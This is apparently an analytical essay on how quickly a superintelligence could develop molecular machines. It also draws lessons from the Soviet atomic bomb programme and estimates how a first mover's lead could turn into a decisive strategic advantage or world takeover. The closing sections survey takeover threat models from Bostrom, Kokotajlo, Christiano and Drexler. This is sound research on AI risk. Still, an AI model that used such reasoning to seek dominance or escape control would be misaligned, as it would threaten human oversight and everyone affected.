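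The computer scientist Nick Szabo doubts that bacteria prove even this much about self-copying. He points out in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that no bacterium is self-sufficient, because it depends on other organisms for food. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly, and that a machine probably has to give up speed to gain generality. The objection also applies to Drexler's bottle, since the chemical plant that made its contents has already done part of the copying. It is weaker against desktop factories supplied by an existing chemical industry, at least until the factories outgrow that industry.

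We also can't use living things to estimate how long the first machine would take to invent. A bacterium copies itself in minutes, but evolution took an enormous time to produce one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that a designer could be much faster, because evolution can only make changes that are useful at every step. An arm that places atoms is useless until it is complete, so evolution would be unlikely to produce one even if it were easy to build. This is a good reason not to treat the absence of such arms in nature as evidence against their feasibility, but we can't infer from it how many failed attempts an intelligent designer would need.

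### Yudkowsky's fast route

Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligence could reach such machines quickly, without waiting for a new factory, because existing biological laboratories can make DNA and proteins to order, with ribosomes doing the molecular construction. In his view, it would design proteins that make the first non-biological tools, and those tools would make stronger and more precise ones. Cells already do something similar when they make bone, using proteins to guide minerals into place. According to If Anyone Builds It, factories based on Drexler's calculations could eventually double every hour.

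The supplement estimates that a superintelligence running on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. If a laboratory took three weeks to make and test a batch of proteins, the superintelligence could do nearly 600 years' worth of human thinking before the results came back. Design time would then be negligible, and the pace of development would depend on how many rounds of experiments have to happen one after another and how long each takes.

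| Time per round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 days | 3 months |
| 3 weeks | 7 months | 6 years |
| 3 months | 2½ years | 25 years |

The shorter times are plausible. In 2006 Drexler wrote that designing and making a new protein could take weeks, and that researchers could design and make a folded DNA structure of a million atoms in one working day. But a round also includes finding out what the new molecule does.

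Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the testing to take very long, because they think the problem mostly requires thought. They call this their best guess and don't say how many rounds of testing it would take. They also accept that early smarter-than-human AI systems might not manage it, and their book's main argument doesn't depend on it. The main question is whether 600 years of thought between experiments would cut the number of rounds from a hundred to ten.

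### Smalley's objections

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering hollow carbon molecules. He made his case in *Scientific American* in 2001 and in an exchange of letters with Drexler that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003.

Smalley argued that a chemical reaction involves several atoms, all affecting one another in a tiny space. To control the reaction, an assembler would need a finger for each atom, but the fingers are made of atoms too, so they would not all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would often bond to the finger and not come off.

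Drexler replied that assemblers don't need such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes don't grip every atom separately, yet they bring molecules together precisely enough for them to react. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, so machines like them could not make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler responded that an assembler would use mechanical arms to bring reactive molecules together without water. Smalley did not accept that a mechanical arm could steer reactions this way.

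Drexler, who was one side of the debate, says it showed that Smalley had refuted only popular fantasies about tiny robots. A more independent assessment came in 2006, when a committee of the US National Research Council examined *Nanosystems*. According to Drexler, the committee concluded that properties such as error rates and speed of operation "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and recommended funding experiments. The thousand-second estimate depends on these properties.

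Ribosomes are programmable machines that build with molecules, so such machines are possible. That settles part of the dispute, but not whether similar machines could work with hard, dry materials. If Smalley was right that they couldn't, a superintelligence might still get very fast growth from engineered biology, but only in things made of protein and wood. To speed up an intelligence explosion, the machines would have to make computers, and living cells don't make anything like a modern chip.

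### Calculation in place of experiment

A superintelligence could avoid many experiments if it could calculate how molecules behave. The technology writer Ramez Naam objects that these calculations take an enormous amount of computing. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports his point that the problems are still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began. The work grows with the square of the system's size in the fastest and least accurate methods, and exponentially in exact quantum calculations.

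With a trillion times more computing, we could handle a system a million times larger if the work grows with the square of the number of particles, but only 40 more particles if each added particle doubles the work. No amount of intelligence will make the exact calculation practical for a machine of a billion atoms on ordinary computers.

Gwern, a writer on AI and statistics, replies that an engineer rarely needs an exact answer to the hardest version of a problem. Chemists use approximations, and a designer can choose a structure that is easy to predict, such as stiff, repetitive diamond parts, which can bend in far fewer ways than a protein. A quantum computer might also do some calculations that ordinary machines can't.

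Naam cited protein folding as a hard problem, but it later became a good example for his critics. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, without simulating how they fold. But it was trained on more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over several decades. Its success shows that software can replace many new experiments once enough old ones exist. Nobody has a comparable archive for diamond-like molecular machines, because nobody has made them. Fast predictions are therefore more likely for the protein part of Yudkowsky's route than for the later steps.

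Experiments on molecules could be quick. The Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* says that trying a new idea can take years or decades in spaceflight but takes minutes or hours in software. It predicts that molecular engineering will be closer to software, even with the first working manipulators, because individual chemical steps take seconds or less. That is plausible once a manipulator exists. Until then, every test has to use today's instruments, and preparing a sample or working out what went wrong can take much longer than the reaction.

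### The first machine

Someone has to build the first assembler without an assembler. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* predicts that it will almost certainly be a device large enough to see, perhaps a modified scanning probe microscope. Such a microscope moves a very sharp tip across a surface and can push single atoms around. In 1998 the company Zyvex was already trying to adapt one.

Such a device would be very slow, because it would have to move large components to place each tiny part. Freitas and Merkle say that assembly time may rise roughly in proportion to the size of the assembler. For example, a microscope that placed one atom every second would need nearly 32 years to build Drexler's billion-atom machine. A thousand microscopes working on separate pieces could do it in under 12 days, if somebody could then join the pieces. The builders could instead start with a much simpler arm and use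 it to make the rest. At one atom a second, the 2,596-atom arm would take about 43 minutes to build, although an arm alone can't copy itself.

Drexler's 2006 proposal avoids most of this work by letting molecules assemble themselves. DNA strands fold into a precise frame, engineered proteins attach at chosen points on it, and these hold stronger or electrically active parts. Trillions of copies can form in one test tube, so the number of atoms hardly matters. The builders would then need to progress from these soft structures to tools that work with hard materials, and Smalley's objections apply to that step.

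It is hard to judge how large that step is. Freitas and Merkle argue that nobody can sensibly say how difficult an assembler is to build until someone has worked out at least one design, and that research problems often look simple once solved. They were confident that assemblers are feasible because they had found many solutions to each problem they studied. Szabo thinks diamond-like machines that copy themselves might not be feasible, because restricting a designer to such stiff parts leaves fewer possible designs, and perhaps none of them can copy itself in practice. Solutions to separate problems don't rule this out, because they also have to work together in one machine.

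### How hard is it?

Claims about the speed of this technology usually rest on an impression of how clever the AI would be. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that almost nobody estimates how hard the technologies are to develop. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a fast-growing population of superhuman AI systems to develop things like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI considers it quite plausible that automated research would make AI systems much better very quickly. But whether those systems could then build such things in two years also depends on how hard the technology is.

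Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose one technology, define it exactly, and estimate how long it would take to develop, given a stated number of AI workers, their thinking speed and the equipment they control. It knows of only one public example, Binder's work on solar power for a robot economy. For molecular machines, a useful estimate would have to include the number of rounds of experiments between today's proteins and a machine that copies itself. We could then tell which row and column of the table of rounds is closest to correct.

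Such estimates can be right about what is possible long before anyone can build it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Engineers still had to develop the engines, pumps and guidance, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples to make a point.

Nobody can model a superintelligence in detail, so Epoch AI suggests first asking whether a billion AI systems, each as good as the best human experts, could develop molecular machines within a few years. If they could, smarter systems could too. If they probably could not, anyone who still expects the machines that soon would have to explain which further abilities would make them possible.

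## The atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

Nobody has ever had a superintelligent designer, so we can't use history to directly test how much time one would save. The closest substitute is a rival that steals a finished design. The United States exploded a plutonium bomb in July 1945, and by October, Soviet spies had sent Moscow a detailed description of it. Even with much of the design work done for them, the Soviets took nearly four more years to explode a close copy, in August 1949.

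An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split in a very fast chain reaction. One such material, uranium-235, makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. Another, plutonium, forms inside a nuclear reactor that runs on ordinary uranium, and chemists can then extract it. A uranium bomb is fairly simple to design, because a charge can fire one piece of uranium at another down a gun barrel. Plutonium starts to react too early for that, so designers of the plutonium bomb had to surround a ball of the metal with explosives and crush it evenly from all sides. This method, called implosion, was much harder to get right.

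### Money and time in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* shows that 63 per cent went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which produced uranium-235, and 21 per cent to Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, received 4 per cent, and research elsewhere received another 4 per cent. The plants therefore cost about eleven times as much as the research and design.

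The share of money spent on design understates its importance. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) points out that scientists were cheap to employ but very scarce, and no country could have hired many more of the best ones during the war. The split between design and building is more even when measured by time. A working bomb came six and a half years after the discovery that uranium atoms can split. The American government showed little interest for the first three and a half years and spent about $15 million, then spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three.

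A designer who knew everything at the start could have skipped most of the first period. But part of that delay came from administration, not thinking. In 1941 the British sent Washington the MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, and the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists.

Design and construction both took place in the last three years. DuPont, the chemical company that built Hanford, released the drawings for the site's first reactor on 4 October 1943, according to the Department of Energy's *100 Area*. Crews marked out the reactor site six days later and finished the reactor in mid-August 1944. It started up on 27 September. The first plutonium left for Los Alamos in early February 1945, sixteen months after the drawings were released. By August, Hanford's three reactors had made enough plutonium for the July test and two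 more bombs.

A better design would have shortened this a little. Soon after the start-up, xenon, a gas that forms as uranium splits, absorbed so many neutrons that it stopped the chain reaction. The Department of Energy puts the delay at several months. The engineers had not learned to expect this from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, which ran at only 1/250 of the power. A superintelligence might have predicted the problem, but only with measurements of xenon that nobody had at the time.

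Two of the separation plants at Oak Ridge were in serious trouble in the summer of 1944. Output improved as engineers repaired them, and also because managers realized they could link three separation processes, feeding slightly enriched uranium from two plants into the third. Linking the processes was a gain from better thinking that needed little new equipment. Oak Ridge was supplying enough uranium-235 for experiments by the spring of 1945 and had enough for one bomb that summer.

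Los Alamos designed the bombs while these plants were under construction, so design and production finished at almost the same time. Its scientists trusted the gun design enough to use it without a full test, so the first uranium bomb to explode was the one that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

### The American stockpile

In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466. The United States then had enough material for one or two, according to Restricted Data, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein. Official figures from the Department of Energy (1993) show that the stockpile grew slowly at first. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of American statistics, gives higher totals.

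| Year | Bombs in the stockpile (Department of Energy) | Bombs built that year (Department of Energy) | Bombs in the stockpile (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 235 |

The official series is probably better, because it comes from the department that inherited the weapons programme's records. By either count, the United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, had very few of them for two years.

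Scarce material was one reason the American stockpile grew slowly at first. Making a kilogram of plutonium requires about four tonnes of uranium, according to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*. But the Americans also produced less than their plants could have. Hanford's operators shut down the first of its three reactors in March 1946 and did not restart it until July 1948. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes how General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, struggled to keep the plants going while he waited to hand the project over to a civilian agency. For a time, technical faults threatened to close more of Hanford.

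The new Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947. It solved the operating problems at Hanford and raised output at Oak Ridge. In the spring of 1948 it tested improved designs that got more bombs out of the same material, which let it double the small stockpile. Bomb-making also moved out of the laboratory. Norris, Cochran and Arkin date the first mass-produced bomb to March 1949. From 1947 to 1949 the official stockpile doubled about every six and a half months. The Americans could probably have started that growth earlier if they had kept bomb-making at its wartime priority.

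### What the spies supplied

The first major leak came in September 1941, when John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. It had little immediate effect because German armies were approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. A year later Stalin ordered a small research project, which the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon led.

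Two ideas that reached Soviet physicists in March 1943 probably mattered more than any drawing. The physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium was mixed evenly with the material that slows its neutrons, and these need enriched uranium, which they didn't have. When they learned that the Americans and British were planning reactors with natural uranium, they almost immediately worked out for themselves that the uranium should be in lumps spaced through the graphite. They also learned that such a reactor would make plutonium and that plutonium would work in a bomb.

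German physicists, who had no such help, measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out as a reactor moderator. They never discovered the error, so they had to depend on scarce heavy water from Norway.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, supplied the most valuable information about the bomb itself. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that Fuchs told the Soviets why plutonium reacts too early. They could not have measured this because they had no plutonium. Other spies at Los Alamos reported on the explosives and on the device at the bomb's centre that starts the reaction. One Soviet participant later estimated that all the intelligence came to about 10,000 typed pages.

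The Soviets also learned a lot legally. The American government published the Smyth Report, a long account of the project, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It left out implosion, but the first printing contained a sentence about the xenon problem that censors removed from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the missing sentence and realised it must be important. This may have saved months of trouble at the Soviet reactor.

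Soviet scientists still had to check the stolen information. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where it came from, so he presented some of it as his own intuition, and many of them believed a second Soviet team was working on the same problems. Stealing the design therefore removed much, but not all, of the design time.

### Uranium first, then plutonium

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the Soviet Union's highest priority. The project grew from perhaps a thousand people earlier that year to more than 600,000 by 1951, about half of whom were mining or looking for uranium.

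The Soviets started with almost no uranium. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes, and in 1943 they had only a couple of tonnes. In August 1945 they still did not know where they would get the rest. Groves had tried to keep them short of uranium by buying up ore around the world, and American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area of Germany that was about to become part of the Soviet zone.

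They missed 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt, which the physicist Yulii Khariton and a colleague found in 1945. Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946. That year the Soviets also found large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany, which supplied much of the early project's uranium.

The first production reactor, in the Urals, began a chain reaction on 10 June 1948. In December, a separation plant beside it began dissolving the used uranium and extracting the plutonium. The test followed on 29 August 1949, with an explosion equivalent to about 22,000 tons of TNT. Holloway recalls that problems closed the reactor for a year, but the test came only fourteen months after the reactor started, so the stoppage before the test must have been much shorter.

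The table compares the plutonium routes of the two countries, starting when each government gave its programme top priority.

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Top priority to first experimental reactor | 3 months (September to December 1942) | 16 months (August 1945 to December 1946) |
| Experimental reactor to first production reactor | 21 months (to September 1944) | 18 months (to June 1948) |
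| Production reactor to first test | 10 months (to July 1945) | 14 months (to August 1949) |
| Total | 34 months | 48 months |

Although the Soviets had the American design, they took fourteen months longer than the Americans to build a bomb. Nearly all of the delay came before their first experimental reactor. Comparing the two countries at that stage is a little unfair, because American physicists had been working towards a reactor since 1939 and already had uranium from the Belgian Congo, while the Soviet Union had lost some 26 million people and much of its industry in the war. Even so, once their experimental reactor was running, the Soviets took 32 months to test a bomb, almost the same as the Americans' 31.

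### How much time did espionage save?

Estimates of the time saved by spying vary partly because some cover Fuchs alone and others cover all Soviet spying. In 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs alone had speeded up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Ord finds that estimates for all Soviet spying usually fall in the same range. The historian Richard Rhodes estimated two years, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 rather than from the American announcements of August 1945. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summarises the less exact estimate in Holloway's book as a saving of months or even years.

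Rhodes may overstate how much the early tip helped. The Soviets learned about plutonium 29 months sooner than they otherwise would have, but for most of that time they had a tiny project and far too little uranium for a reactor. They could do useful laboratory work but could not begin to make plutonium.

The stolen plans for the bomb itself may have saved even less. Khariton's design laboratory opened in the spring of 1946 and had no plutonium to put in a bomb until 1949. Los Alamos had developed implosion in about a year after giving up on the plutonium gun in the summer of 1944. A Soviet team working without the plans could have taken three times as long and still finished at about the same time as the plutonium plant. It might have taken even longer, since Ord thinks even the Americans would probably have been too late without three exceptional experts. But Khariton told Holloway that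 he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly, which suggests they valued the certainty as well as the time saved.

Stealing the implosion design can't have saved the Soviets much more than two years, though spies may also have helped with uranium enrichment. The Soviets had enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1951, and a gun-type uranium bomb was easy to design. If they had failed completely at implosion, they could probably have tested a uranium bomb about two years after their actual first test.

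This evidence suggests that espionage saved the Soviet Union around a year in total, perhaps two, mostly by showing early which methods worked. For comparison, Kurchatov estimated that the uranium in Neustadt saved a year. New evidence could still change this estimate of what espionage saved. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that two historians had identified another Soviet agent, Oscar Seborer, but were still waiting for files that might show what he passed on.

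The date of the Soviet test depended on when there was enough plutonium. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss the deadline. Even if the Soviets had received a perfect bomb design in August 1945, they would still have needed the ore, the reactor and the separation plant to produce the plutonium.

### The lead that officials expected

American intelligence analysts predicted in October 1946 that the Soviet Union would be able to produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. A CIA history shows that they kept to that estimate with little change until the first Soviet test in 1949. The estimate implied an American lead of roughly four and a half to eight years, and the actual lead was just over four. The test came only a few months before the period they had predicted, but it still shocked Washington. Kurchatov had aimed to have the bomb by 1947,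 two years earlier.

Groves's attempt to corner the supply of uranium may have encouraged false confidence. At the end of 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. But low-grade ore is common, and the Soviets found as much as they needed once they made it a priority.

### Why the monopoly did not bring dominance

For four years, the United States was the only country that could make atomic bombs. It did not turn this monopoly into a decisive strategic advantage, in large part because its stockpile was small. By the official count, the stockpile did not reach the air force's minimum of 123 bombs until 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

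The bombs were also hard to deliver. The wartime programme had modified only 46 B-29 bombers to carry them. Each bomb was more than ten feet long, weighed over five tons and was normally stored in pieces. A trained crew needed almost a day to assemble one, according to Weapons and Warfare.

Even a much larger stockpile might not have won a war against the Soviet Union. Holloway describes a later study by the Russian weapons laboratory, which concluded that the roughly 1,000 fission bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have been enough. The study also concluded that by 1957, with about 5,000 weapons and the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, the Americans could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. The finding about 1953 comes from the side that would have been the target, and it does not mean that the damage would have been small, since two bombs had killed some 200,000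 people in Japan by the end of 1945.

Few Americans knew how weak the arsenal was. President Truman learned its true state only in 1947. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in a 1949 speech that only a few officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes the speech. Secrecy hid the weakness from the Soviets, but it also made it harder for American leaders to plan around the bomb or notice that they needed more bombs.

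The rest was political choice. After the war the United States sent its soldiers home, and there was little support for attacking a recent ally. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped the bomb would give him leverage in negotiations. Stalin expected this and decided to show that he could not be intimidated. He did not think the Americans would start a war soon, so he could refuse concessions while the Soviet bomb project continued.

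In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all atomic materials, eventually including its own bombs, under an international authority. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections, and the talks failed. A paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) concludes that radical plans like this one can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that the support can be weak and cynical.

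A government more willing to use force could have tried to gain more from the four-year monopoly. It would have had to restart production in 1945, build more aircraft, and threaten or attack before the Soviet test. The American experience shows that a monopoly does not produce dominance by itself, but it is much weaker evidence of what a ruthless leader with several hundred bombs could have done.

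### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Soviet case is a good guide to a rival that has a design but lacks the materials and plants, but not to one that already has the hardware. A thief who copies a trained AI model and owns enough chips can run it within minutes, whereas a thief who copies a bomb design must still obtain the plutonium. Ord guesses that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key AI ideas to rivals within about two months to two years. How quickly the rivals could use them would depend on how much computing power they already had.

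The fifty American bombs of 1948 also did nothing to help design better bombs or produce the next fifty, so having more bombs did not by itself extend the American lead in knowledge. AI systems that improve their successors, however, could extend their owner's lead in software while the rival was still building data centres. A four-year delay would then harm the rival far more than it harmed Stalin.

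The shortage of materials could last longer too. Groves could not keep uranium from the Soviets because there was plenty of it in the ground, but a country that can't buy EUV lithography machines would have to learn to make them itself, including the mirrors and light sources.

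## How long a first mover stays ahead

The Soviet Union caught up with the United States because it could eventually build the same plants. In an intelligence explosion, a rival's chances would depend on how large an advantage the first mover gets from its lead, and on whether the rival can act before the first mover builds the hardware that provides that advantage. If the economy doubled every week, a one-month lead would be enormous. Even a lead of several years may give the first mover no advantage if somebody stops its factories from opening.

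### What a lead is worth

Suppose two countries grow along the same path, but one of them started later. The first mover then has

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

times as much as its rival of whatever is doubling, such as chips, robots or factories. The exponent is the number of doublings that fit into the lead.

| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
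| 2 weeks | 1.03 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 2 times | 20 times |
| 4 months | 1.26 times | 16 times | 170,000 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 128 times | 1.5 billion times |

If robot industry doubles about once a year at first, a four-month lead gives the first mover only 26 per cent more capacity than its rival. Binder gives the example of a two-year lead, which at that pace would mean four times the rival's production. He thinks this would decide a military contest, because an automated economy needs no workers to make weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them.

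If the doubling time is falling, a constant four-month lead gives the first mover a growing advantage, because more doublings fit into those four months. Forethought cites an estimate that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year. At that rate, a four-month lead means having a little more than twice the effective compute.

The formula assumes that both sides have equally large industries at the same stage. If the first mover has a third of its rival's industry, it needs a 19-month lead to draw level when both double every year, or a seven-week lead when both double every month. A country could therefore develop advanced AI after its rival and still end up with more industry. Davidson and MacAskill discuss this possibility in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* and suggest that authoritarian states may be better placed to expand industry quickly.

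The largest numbers in the table are also unrealistic. Forethought estimated that chip production on Earth could grow by about five orders of magnitude, and weekly doubling would reach that limit in under four months. The first mover would then stop growing, and its rival would catch up unless the first mover had used its temporary advantage to prevent it.

### Leads in 2026 and in earlier races

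The best-measured lead in AI is the lead of closed models over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found a lag of three months and 7 points.

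How far open models lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found them about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because outside companies run the open models for private tests, and a badly configured server lowers a model's score. If the correction is right, the leader's advantage is much larger, because doubling the length of a lead squares the advantage. With monthly doubling, a lead of eight months instead of four would give a 256-fold advantage instead of a 16-fold one.

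None of these figures measures one company's lead over its nearest rival. A rival with its own closed model may be only weeks behind, and a developer that keeps its best model to itself may be further ahead than public tests can show. The figures also all come from years when people still did most of the research.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has a table of when different countries acquired strategically important technologies. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises the gaps between the leading project and the next as a few months to a few years. The space race was at the short end, as the first American satellite went up less than four months after the first Soviet one in October 1957. The longer gaps included four years for the atomic bomb.

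Rivals can also misjudge who is ahead. In November 1957, a month after that first satellite, the Gaither Report told the American government that the Soviet Union was opening a "missile gap". The United States sped up its missile programme in response to the supposed gap, but satellite photographs later showed that it had been ahead. *Are you really in a race?* uses the episode as a warning.

### Build time against response time

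To respond to a first mover, a rival has to notice what is happening, decide what to do and do it. If this takes less time than the first mover needs to build the hardware, the rival can still affect the outcome.

In the first scenario, an AI developer has used up the gains from software and chip design and needs a new chip factory. With a superintelligence planning the work, construction takes a year, raising the yield takes four months, and the first large order takes another four, for a total of 20 months. A rival government spots the site after three months, argues about it for six, and spends three more persuading suppliers not to ship the lithography machines from the Netherlands. By then, 12 months have passed. The building is ready for the machines, and the first large delivery of chips would have been eight months away.

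In the second, the developer needs no new hardware. In Eth and Davidson's fast case, software becomes 32 times more efficient in about ten and a half weeks. A rival that needs a year to respond would be more than nine months late. It would be late even in their slow case, where a similar gain takes ten months. It would probably also notice later, because the developer would be using the same data centres and the same amount of power as before.

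In Grace's summary, Bostrom thought that governments could easily monitor very large projects but might never find a small one that was secret from the start. They might also overlook a project in plain sight, for instance if companies and academics insisted that their research was harmless. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) lists states' ability to understand and adapt to changing conditions among the main functions that AI may strengthen or threaten. Better analysis using AI could shorten the three months that noticing takes in the first example, but perhaps not the six months in which ministers and allies argue.

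The first mover's lead also depends on how the rival responds. Suppose that in the ninth month the rival decides to build its own factory instead of blocking the first mover's. With an equally good planner, it finishes in month 29, nine months behind, because of the time it spent noticing and deciding. Without such a planner, it has to build at today's pace. Construction takes about 22 months on average, and an advanced process needs another year to reach a good yield, so the rival's first large order arrives around month 47, more than two years after the first mover's.

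Build time therefore protects rivals until the leader's hardware exists, then slows their efforts to catch up. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report that models two competing blocs, Sytsma (2026) uses published build times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. From these he infers that a hardware gap would halve in roughly two to seven years if nothing else widened it.

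### Can a short lead bring dominance?

Bostrom says that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not it uses them. His main argument is that a fast explosion widens any gap between projects. Suppose the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence takes six months, and the second project is four months behind. When the first project finishes, the second has completed only a third of its own transition, and if progress accelerates, nearly all of the gain comes in the remaining two-thirds.

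In a reply written for Grace's summary of the book, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives two reasons why new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, and it makes more money by selling the technology than by hiding it. To outcompete everyone else, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

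The growth of the leading companies has weakened that calculation since 2014. Multiplying $1 billion by 10,000 gives $10 trillion. A company that spends $180 billion a year, as Google planned to invest in 2026, would need a gain of about 56 times to reach that figure. That is still very large, but software alone might produce it if the explosion is strong.

A reader objected to Christiano that someone could dominate the world by defeating its armies, without outproducing it. Christiano answered that governments are already good at taking things by force, so an extremely productive AI company would probably lose its assets to a government before it could seize anyone else's. This seems right as long as the company's power depends on data centres that soldiers can seize.

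Grace adds that an AI can be enormously capable without giving anyone dominance. If a developer rents copies to thousands of organisations, the copies may together do more than all of humanity, but each works for the organisation that rents it.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that the first state with working molecular assemblers could build a decisive military force almost overnight. He hoped that democracies would be first and would use their lead to build defences. Replicators that double every 1,000 seconds would complete 86 doublings in a day, so a one-day lead would let the first mover use all the raw material it could reach. His conclusion follows if build time is close to zero, but the first assembler might still need years of experiments, during which others could notice and respond.

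*The free world must prevail*, in Situational Awareness, compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons and predicts that it will give a decisive military advantage. The comparison is less encouraging for a first mover than it sounds, because the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years without achieving dominance.

#### Slow growth, long leads

Even without a sudden explosion, one project might gain a decisive lead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumes the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. In that case, he thinks there is a more than 30 per cent chance that a single project could take over the world if it chose to.

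Kokotajlo starts from the history of weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships did the same to them. He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress goes 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as 30 years did at the historical pace. At 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough.

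A project can get such a lead even if it makes fewer discoveries than all the others combined. In Kokotajlo's toy model, every project can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones. As an illustration, suppose nine projects each make 10 discoveries a year and publish half of them, while a tenth makes 12 and publishes none. Each year the tenth gains 45 public discoveries and 12 of its own, for a total of 57, while each of the others gains the 45 public ones and its own 5 secret ones, for a total of 50. The tenth project pulls ahead of each of the others by seven discoveries a year, though it makes only about an eighth of all discoveries.

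The result holds only if the nine others keep publishing. If they shared everything among themselves and nothing with the leader, they would gain 90 discoveries a year and the leader would gain 12. Kokotajlo replies that such coalitions would be hard to organise, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a coalition that could keep its secrets would be one project with a decisive advantage.

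Secrets also leak. England tried to keep its early industrial machines at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans and expertise. Kokotajlo argues that a company can keep secrets more easily than a whole economy can, and that spies and gossiping employees will pass them on at about the present speed even if research goes 100 times faster. He also expects investors to stay patient, so the leader would not have to reveal its methods by selling products. He describes this as an argument by analogy and says he is not very sure of it.

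A larger problem with Kokotajlo's analogy is that the winning fleets in his examples had to be built as well as designed. If research runs at 100 times normal speed, a one-year lead gives a century of extra design work, but only three years of extra shipbuilding if construction is three times faster. His conversion holds only if factories speed up about as much as research, or if the designs are so good that a few new weapons are enough.

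### Who controls each feedback loop

The harder a feedback loop is to run, the more parties can influence it. Forethought discusses how this affects the distribution of power.

| What has to improve | Who controls it | Countries likely to be involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms | United States | Possibly very high |
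| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | Lower |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | All of these, plus mining, construction and energy firms | The above, China, the Gulf states and many others | Lowest |

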